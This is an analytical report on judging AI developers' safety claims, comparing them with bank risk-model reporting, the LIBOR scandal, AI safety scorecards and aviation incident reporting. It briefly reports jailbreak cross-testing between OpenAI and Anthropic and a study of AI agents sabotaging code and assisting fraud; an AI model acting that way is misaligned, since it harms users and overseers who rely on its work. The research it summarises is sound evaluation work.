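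In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share. They used American regulators' records covering 15 banks and 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan with estimates from at least two banks, they measured how far each estimate was from the median. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

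Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point. For a typical loan, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the share of the loan that counts towards capital requirements from 90% to 75%, so the bank needs about a sixth less capital for it.

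Plosser and Santos considered several more innocent explanations. The pattern appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, so it did not merely reflect a less cautious temperament at banks with little capital. It was even stronger among banks that had just arranged a loan, which had less choice about taking part. This suggests that banks with little capital were not just joining the loans they felt optimistic about. Incompetence would make estimates inaccurate, but not consistently too low relative to other banks' estimates.

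The link with capital was also stronger for riskier borrowers, for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, and for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict an estimate. The estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same main conclusions.

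Plosser and Santos say clearly that they measured each bank's bias relative to other banks, whose median estimate can itself be wrong. Suppose a borrower's true chance of defaulting is 3%, and three banks report 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The middle bank appears unbiased although it reports only half the risk, and the most accurate bank appears too pessimistic. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan. With two banks, the median is halfway between their estimates, so an honest bank appears exactly as biased as one that understates the risk.

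Actual defaults can help show which estimates were too low. Plosser and Santos describe a German study by Behn and colleagues of banks that used their own models for some loans and a standard formula for others. The banks reported lower probabilities of default for the loans whose capital requirements depended on their own models, but those loans defaulted more often than the others.

A newer study, *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026), is less damning. It used other confidential data from the Federal Reserve and also found that banks disagree a great deal. For a typical syndicate, the highest and lowest estimates for the same borrower were 0.51 percentage points apart, about 90% of the median estimate. But banks with more capital did not report systematically different risks on average.

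Much of the disagreement came from differences in the banks' models and information. Among borrowers in transportation, for instance, the weight banks gave to a company's profits varied about fourfold. Banks tended to consider a borrower less risky if they had a longer relationship with it. Pessimistic banks were more likely to leave the syndicate later, which suggests they believed their own estimates. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues conclude that information explains more of the differences than the wish to save capital does, though they cannot rule out some bias.

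Comparing banks' reports on a shared borrower shows that the banks themselves differ, but a regulator needs further evidence to tell whether a low estimate reflects bias or better information. If it automatically corrected every low estimate, it would sometimes penalise the bank that knew the borrower best.

### Supervisory benchmarking

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, publishes annual comparisons of banks' internal models. In one, banks apply their models to the same imaginary portfolio of traded assets. A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025) describes a round with 43 banks from 13 jurisdictions. Because every bank assesses the same portfolio, differences in the results must come from the models or from how the banks understood the instructions. The exercise can't show whether a bank applies its model as carefully to its own assets as to a test it knows its supervisor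 will see.

An AI evaluator could borrow this idea by sending every developer the same written description of a safety test and asking whether the company would count it as "completed before broad internal deployment". If one developer says yes to a test that ran for an afternoon and another says no, the evaluator would learn that their survey answers mean different things. This takes little effort and requires no one to reveal secrets, but a developer could apply a strict standard to the imaginary test and a generous one to its own.

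The EBA's comparison for ordinary lending is less exact. It groups real loans into classes such as mortgages and compares the banks' average estimates for each class, so some of the differences arise because the banks have different customers. According to EBA (2026), supervisors must investigate banks that diverge significantly from most of their peers, as well as cases where banks in general show little agreement. If a bank's approach understates its capital requirement and differences in risk do not explain this, supervisors must take corrective action. Investigating a bank with unusual results can show whether its estimates or those of its peers are closer to the truth.

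In the 2025 exercise, supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate on average. They found unjustified deviations that understated risk in about 10–13% of estimates in several types of lending, while unjustified overstatements rarely exceeded 5%. This imbalance would be expected if banks prefer to hold less capital. However, when the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the results to identify new cases of possible understatement, the most common answer (49%) was that they had not. In many cases they were already dealing with the problem. An AI regulator that has inspected few developers might learn more from such a comparison, but would also find it harder to tell which deviations were justified.

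Between 2015 and 2025, the range that contained nearly all banks' average estimated probabilities of default for corporate loans narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The range for the middle half of banks hardly changed, so most of the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. The EBA suggests that regulators' efforts to make banks' methods more uniform may have caused this.

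That could mean that the outliers have improved their models. But a bank that expects an investigation whenever it stands out also has a reason to move towards the middle, wherever that is. Plosser and Santos warned that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe.

Actual defaults provide a partial check on banks' estimates. The EBA compared the estimates with ten years of default rates and found that they were higher on average in every class of loan. That is somewhat reassuring, since the main worry is that banks understate risk. Estimates also tended to be higher at banks with more defaults. Yet banks with similar default records reported very different probabilities, and the EBA wants to investigate why over the next few years. It also tested whether banks' estimates of losses after a default differed because some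 banks had more collateral, such as property they could seize from the borrower. Among corporate loans, the ratio of loans to collateral explained only 15% of the variation.

### AI developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for two Claude models alongside those for four of its own, and Anthropic published its findings on OpenAI's models on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

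OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were especially good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a tendency to cooperate with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more susceptible to misuse than models that reason before they answer.

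If a developer and a competitor both report that a model resists a certain attack, their agreement is more convincing than that of two banks assessing a loan they share. Both banks save capital by understating the loan's risk, so they may be wrong in the same direction. A developer wants its model to seem safe, but a competitor has some reason to find fault with it. In the cross-testing, though, each company knew that the other would publish results about its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

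The two companies' results are difficult to compare because the companies used different tests, whereas in the bank studies every bank answered the same question about the same borrower. OpenAI says it did not aim for exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. One of its tests reused prompts that people had found by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Because these prompts targeted OpenAI's models, OpenAI expected the Claude models to do well, and they did. They might have done worse against prompts designed for them. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and after OpenAI accounted for these, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario.

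A stricter version would have both companies run the same tests on both companies' models. The results would show whether a company repeatedly graded its own models more generously than its competitor did, much as the records of shared loans showed which banks gave low estimates. Even this would test models, not safety practices. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface, and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for the purpose. OpenAI could not have learned from this whether Anthropic tests its models before staff use them, or how well it protects the models' files.

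A second round has not yet happened. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item based on that report, gives some of the terms, which the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that they abandoned the deal after it had reached the contract stage. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still working with Anthropic and Google on safety measures.

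One-way testing has continued because it doesn't need a contract between the companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up earlier experiments on models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper describes four further kinds of failure in models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Outsiders can repeat such experiments on any model they can access, but they can't test a developer's most capable model if the developer keeps it for internal use.

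### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Banks used it to set the interest on mortgages and company loans, and on financial contracts with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow shortly before 11 a.m. in London. A bank did not need to have borrowed anything that day, so its submission could be based entirely on judgement.

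The benchmark was a *trimmed average*. In 2008 the US dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the remaining eight. This limited any single bank's influence but did not remove it.

Suppose a bank's honest submission of 3.08% is the highest of the middle eight, but it submits 2.50% instead. The calculation discards this as one of the four lowest, but the submission that had been fourth-lowest, say 2.96%, moves into the middle eight. LIBOR falls by (3.08 − 2.96)/8, or 0.015 percentage points, and an even lower submission would not reduce it further. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that change is worth $375,000.

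Trimming doesn't help when banks misstate their rates in the same direction. If all 16 submit rates that are 0.3 percentage points too low, the benchmark is also 0.3 points too low, and no bank stands out.

Banks had two motives to misstate their rates. First, their traders held contracts that gained or lost value as LIBOR moved, and some asked the colleagues who made the submissions to raise or lower them. Second, banks wanted to protect their reputations. Each bank's submission appeared next to its competitors' every day, and a high one suggested that lenders considered the bank risky. During the financial crisis, that could scare off the lenders it depended on.

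Barclays submitted relatively high rates in 2007, and journalists began to ask whether it was in trouble. The UK's Financial Services Authority later found that managers had told staff to lower the submissions so that the bank would not put its "head above the parapet". Barclays staff thought other banks were understating their borrowing costs. In April 2008, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting an honest rate.

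Banks that submitted Libor estimates had the same incentive to herd as managers who worry about their reputations. A bank that believed its competitors' submissions were too low could report its true borrowing cost and look weaker than they did, or submit a low figure too. The submissions therefore stayed close together even as lenders grew more worried about particular banks. If a regulator had treated the median as correct in 2007 and investigated the outliers, it would have started with Barclays, whose high submissions may well have been closer to the truth than most.

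In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared the banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debts against default, and reported that several banks seemed to be understating their borrowing costs. The comparison could not prove misconduct, because the cost of this insurance also depends on other things. The strongest evidence came from the banks' emails and chat messages. In June 2012, British and American authorities fined Barclays a total of about £290 million, and other banks later received large penalties.

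Even with the messages, it was hard to say what an honest submission would have been. If a bank could plausibly borrow at anything from 3.00% to 3.04%, a trader who asks for 3.04% is asking for a number the bank might have chosen anyway. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders, one for manipulating LIBOR and the other its euro equivalent, because the trial judges had wrongly told the juries that a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. AI developers' survey answers also leave room for judgement. A company that says it has implemented "most" of its safety framework may have chosen the most flattering description it could defend.

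After the scandal, LIBOR's administrators began to wait three months before publishing each bank's submission. This reduced the pressure on banks to match one another, because a high submission no longer caused alarm the same day, but it also made outsiders wait longer to check individual banks. A survey of AI developers could similarly publish combined results at once and individual answers later, though even an old answer can embarrass a company.

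The delay did not solve the more basic problem that banks had largely stopped making the loans LIBOR was supposed to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gave the example of one currency and loan length for which about a dozen banks submitted rates every working day, although between them they had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. The rest of the time they relied on their judgement, and they had seen what could happen to a bank whose judgement investigators later questioned.

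Many panel banks wanted to leave. Taking part exposed them to legal risk, while the benefits went to everyone who used the benchmark. Each departure would have shrunk the panel and put more responsibility on the remaining banks. The regulator could legally force banks to stay for a time but did not want to rely on this power indefinitely, so it got them to agree to stay until the end of 2021. Most versions of LIBOR ended then, and the main dollar ones followed in June 2023. The main replacements are based on actual overnight loans, which leaves far less room for judgement.

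No regulator makes AI developers keep answering a voluntary survey. If insurers or government buyers began to rely on the results, a careless answer would carry more legal risk, and a developer could avoid that risk by not answering the next survey.

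## Surveys and scorecards of AI developers

Several outside groups collect and compare what AI developers report. Two of these comparisons, the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also record which companies answered their questions. Their results show how the companies that answer differ from those that don't, although neither publisher can check most of the answers.

### The AI Safety Index

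In the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Its staff gathered public evidence and emailed each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then read the evidence in the domains they knew best and graded each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

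The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 (a C- on the index's scale), and the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58 (an F). Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai (0.88) was only 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

The four's scores may make their safety practices look weaker than they are, because the survey itself affects the scores. Returning it is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. This direct effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, returning the survey would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points.

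Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Companies with unpublished policies can get credit for them by describing them in the survey. Reviewers can't give credit to a company that neither publishes its policy nor answers the questions, even if its policy is equally good.

The "current harms" domain provides a rough check on how much answering the survey raises a company's grades. Its evidence comes mostly from safety benchmarks that outsiders run and from publicly reported incidents, so answering helps a company little there. With letter grades converted to numbers, the companies that answered still average about 1.8 in this domain, and the others about 0.6. The gap is somewhat larger in risk assessment (1.5 points) and governance (1.4), where more of the evidence comes from the survey.

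This suggests that the companies that answered perform better on what outsiders can see, and that answering raises their grades a little further. But there are only nine companies, and a reviewer impressed by a company's openness may grade it generously in other domains too. Benchmarks also test how models behave, so they provide little evidence about practices such as testing models before internal use.

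### Who answered in each edition

The table shows which companies answered the survey in the last three editions, with their overall scores in the last two.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No answer | Answered (2.67) | Answered (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered (2.31) | Answered (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Answered (2.08) | Answered (2.01) |
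| Meta | No answer | No answer (1.10) | Answered (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered (1.12) | Answered (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | No answer (0.98) | No answer (0.87) |
| xAI | Answered | Answered (1.17) | No answer (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer (1.02) | No answer (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | No answer (0.33) |

In July 2025, a company's failure to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey would have been a poor guide to its grade. Only three of the seven companies had answered (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind finished in the top three without answering. By December both had answered, and only low-scoring companies had not. This looks a little like unravelling, with the strongest companies answering first and Meta following, except that xAI then stopped answering.

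In the December edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey, and only Meta did. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, while xAI's fell by 0.52 after it stopped answering. We would expect both changes if answering raises scores. But the score of DeepSeek, which answered neither time, fell by 0.55, and the scores of the six companies whose participation did not change fell by 0.17 on average. The institute also added two indicators and changed some of the reviewers, so the effect of answering is hard to isolate.

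xAI's grades fell from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. That could be because the reviewers had less evidence, because xAI's practices had got worse, or both. The Future of Life Institute's own caveat applies here, since it finds it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also left out some important practices altogether, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models' files, because they rarely disclose this.

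Expert reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover such things as the energy used in training, the outside groups that tested the model before release, and the measures that protect it from theft. A company gets a point for disclosing the information, even if the practice it describes is poor.

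The team asked 23 companies to prepare reports, and seven did. The team wrote reports on six more from public information because it considered them too important to leave out, for a total of 13. Among the rest, Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not respond, and several others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined.

Of the companies that declined, one said it was not really an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said such transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept as a general rule, because the three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses.

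According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The share fell partly because the team contacted more companies, but also because only half of the 14 companies that reported in 2024 did so again. With 30% reporting, the upper and lower bounds on the share of contacted companies that follow a yes-or-no practice are 70 percentage points apart, because all or none of the companies that didn't report might follow it.

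A company that ignores one survey may answer another. The two indexes approached seven of the same companies in the first half of 2025, and four of them cooperated with only one index. xAI and Zhipu AI answered the Future of Life Institute but did not prepare a transparency report, while Google and Meta did the reverse. OpenAI took part in both. Anthropic and DeepSeek answered neither, though both commented on the transparency team's draft scores. If a developer did not answer one survey, an evaluator should therefore look for its answers elsewhere before estimating them from its peers. The pattern also suggests that companies often skip a survey because they object to it or lack time for it, rather than because they want to hide everything.

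### What companies reveal when asked

The seven companies that prepared their own reports scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the team wrote. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Companies can reveal information that outsiders could not have found, and those that agree to take part may be more open anyway.

To separate the two, they looked at six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released its model's weights. The companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group scored about a third higher on these indicators, but more than twice as high overall. Most of the overall gap seems to come from the extra information in the companies' own reports, though six indicators and 13 companies are a small sample.

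Some companies also appear silent because evaluators miss information they have published. When the team sent out its initial scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points before publication. The team also had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that had not prepared reports. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed. The agent missed things too, and people had to check its findings.

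In 2023 the index's team used only public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 the team asked companies for information directly, and 14 prepared reports. These companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose to 58. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points.

Some of the information that companies had earlier left out therefore already existed, and some of it was not embarrassing. Several companies, for example, explained that they had not used human labour to create training data. An evaluator who had treated each gap in 2023 as a bad sign would often have been wrong. But companies could choose which gaps to fill and presumably started with the easy and flattering ones, so the information still missing may have been worse. Some companies had also set up new internal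 processes for the index, so some of the information may not have existed a year earlier.

One indicator covers how developers protect a model's files from theft, a safety practice that outsiders care about a great deal. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were meeting those commitments. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures against theft, some because the team had asked. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups of companies differ, and a description does not show that the measures work.

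Companies can also stop disclosing information. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed no provider. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. In such cases, a company's own earlier answer may be a better guide than its peers' current ones, as long as the evaluator allows that it may be out of date.

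Other companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its omissions, such as the danger that details about training data would help someone poison it. These reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give them.

### Why the biggest companies score alike

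The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that works on safety and security with support from large AI companies. The five members in the 2025 transparency index all scored near the middle: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Wan and colleagues rank them fourth to eighth out of 13. By these scores, Meta is ninth, one point behind DeepSeek, but the five are still close together.

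Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This resembles the reputational herding described earlier, in which the safest position is the one everyone else holds. The suggestion could also explain why companies outside the forum rank at both extremes, since IBM's business customers may reward openness while Midjourney's customers may not care.

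The forum might also coordinate what its members disclose. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for this, though they think the forum may coordinate how members meet their voluntary commitments to governments. A simpler possibility is that the five companies get similar scores because they face similar circumstances, without paying attention to one another. All are large and closely watched, and have the staff to write detailed policies on acceptable use and privacy, which earn many points. They are more guarded about how they build their models, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits and competition.

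The pattern could also be partly due to chance. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would fall within six consecutive places only about 3% of the time, but the researchers also compared companies by business model, region, release strategy and several other characteristics. One striking pattern is less surprising among that many comparisons.

Companies with similar totals can also differ on individual indicators. Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 100 indicators each pair of companies got the same result on. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched the other four forum members on only 65 to 68, but matched Alibaba and xAI, which are not members, on 75 each.

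In these figures, two companies also match when neither discloses the required information. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed it on 33 indicators and neither did on 52, so most of their matches come from non-disclosure. Midjourney and xAI scored only 14 each, so they match on at least 72 indicators even if they have no disclosures in common. Matches where neither company discloses anything give an evaluator no evidence about whether their hidden practices are alike.

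Suppose an evaluator had predicted Anthropic's disclosures by copying OpenAI's results. OpenAI disclosed enough on 35 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic did too on 33 of those. Anthropic also disclosed enough on 13 of the 65 indicators where OpenAI did not. The evaluator would have been right on 85 indicators but would have missed more than a quarter of the things Anthropic disclosed, even though the two companies are one of the most similar pairs in the index.

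Anthropic has published a description of how it detects serious incidents and reports them to the authorities. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its policy in 2026, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. An evaluator who assumed that OpenAI had such a policy because Anthropic did would have been wrong. California law requires both companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so the law is a better basis than Anthropic's policy for predicting what OpenAI will do.

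### Safety frameworks with the same headings

Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur in these frameworks and records which frameworks contain each one.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
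| Security for the model's files | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The average framework contains more than seven of the nine. An evaluator looking only at this table could reasonably assume that a thirteenth company would have most of them too.

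The frameworks look much less alike in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) assessed the frameworks of the same 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

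All 12 frameworks contain something about accountability, but seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer. The commitments are also often vague. Many companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which leaves them free not to take it.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. That is well above Anthropic's 34%, which suggests that the frameworks are not close copies of one another, because combining close copies would add very little. The result also shows that every company could improve its framework by borrowing provisions that a competitor has already accepted.

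Similar words can also set different standards. METR quotes companies' thresholds for considering a model dangerous because it could help people make biological or other weapons. Anthropic's refers to "significantly" helping people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is based on expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another, and the companies could all still report having a threshold for such weapons.

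Some of the shared wording has a known source. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the samples' format. They also note that Google's latest framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists as a systemic risk. Similar wording is better evidence of similar practice when it comes from a shared rule, such as the EU code, than when it comes from a template. Advisers can also spread wording from one framework to another. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, had helped the developer G42 write its framework. That framework came third in the assessment.

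Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it has written in its framework. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. In its summary of the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute goes further and calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on the contrast between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave commercially and politically.

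Rankings also depend on what the evaluator counts. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on some points. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A peer group chosen by safety ratings will therefore depend on which ratings are used.

### Reports to the G7 and within the industry

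The G7 countries have a voluntary reporting scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. In September 2025 the OECD also published Perset and Fialho Esposito's review of the submissions, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, which the Future of Life Institute describes as one of the first comparative views of companies' governance and risk management.

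A review like this can describe only the companies that took part. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports to the G7 scheme. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, did not. The three that submitted average 2.32 on the index, compared with 0.77 for the other three. Taking part in the scheme is one of the index's indicators, so the comparison is partly circular, but the volunteers are clearly not a typical sample. A practice that every submission describes could still be rare among companies that did not submit.

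An aggregated report, which pools several firms' reports so that no firm can be identified, can reveal even less. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared anything or what kinds of incidents were involved. An outsider can infer that some members shared information, but not whether Meta, for instance, shared ten reports or only received other members' reports.

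### The pace of research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Reports from inside a company can also be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that an internal survey on how people used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the report's argument had overlooked a way in which AI research might speed up substantially.

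METR has since studied the pace of Anthropic's research directly, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. An evaluator might be tempted to treat a finding about Anthropic's pace as a guide to Google DeepMind's, because both companies are among the top three in the AI Safety Index and Anthropic and Google matched on 77 of the 100 transparency indicators.

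That similarity is weaker than it looks. Of the 77 matches, 45 are on indicators where neither company disclosed enough. The other 32 concern what the two companies publish, which has little to do with how much their models speed up their research.

The pace of research is also not a safety practice. Two companies whose research is speeding up at different rates might still test their models the same way, especially if the same laws apply to both. Their testing might also differ more, since a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. To find out, an outside group would have to examine the same practice at both companies using the same method.

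## Case histories: confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Since the 1970s, the aviation and nuclear power industries have run programmes through which pilots and plant operators regularly report their own mistakes to outsiders, on condition that the details stay confidential. The results show what an evaluator can learn from confidential reports, and what remains unknown about people and firms that don't file any.

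### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, recounts that the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

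The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. The agency promised not to use reports against the people who filed them, but according to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive the reports. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which studied human error in aviation but had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976.

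The rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle each report:

1. Someone who has made a mistake or noticed a hazard files a report. Most are pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or dispatchers, but anyone can do it. The form includes a strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
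3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, removes other identifying details from the report and destroys the original.
5. Some of the reports go into a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* gives the share as less than 20%.

Some alerts lead to small fixes. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake the pavement there for part of a taxi route.

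The FAA cannot use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the people involved. If the FAA learns of the same mistake another way, for example from a controller who saw it, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the stamped strip, although the FAA may still record a violation. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, did not show that the pilot was unqualified, and came at least five years after any earlier violation the FAA had established.

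Reports of crimes and accidents are not protected. NASA passes both to the FAA with names attached, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board. For all other reports, the FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and was generally getting over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Processing reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

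Most of these reports no longer come directly from the people who wrote them. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates an intake of 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100, or 85%. Airline employees file these reports with a company programme, and the airline sends selected parts to NASA. NASA's earlier paper warned that people may be less frank with a company programme, and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. NASA is still independent, but for most reports it now depends on what employers collect and pass on.

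### What voluntary reports can't show

NASA's paper on the case for confidential reporting warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, "although they are sometimes treated as such". On its data portal, the FAA similarly advises against using them to determine trends or how common different events are. Some people have never heard of the reporting system, some consider an incident too minor to report, and some file mainly to avoid a penalty. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

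Suppose pilots at two airlines each fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times a year. Pilots at the first airline report 60% of these errors, and pilots at the second report 10%. An analyst who counted reports would find 600 at the first and 100 at the second, and conclude that the first was six times as dangerous. The second airline may even be worse in other ways, if its pilots keep quiet because they fear their managers.

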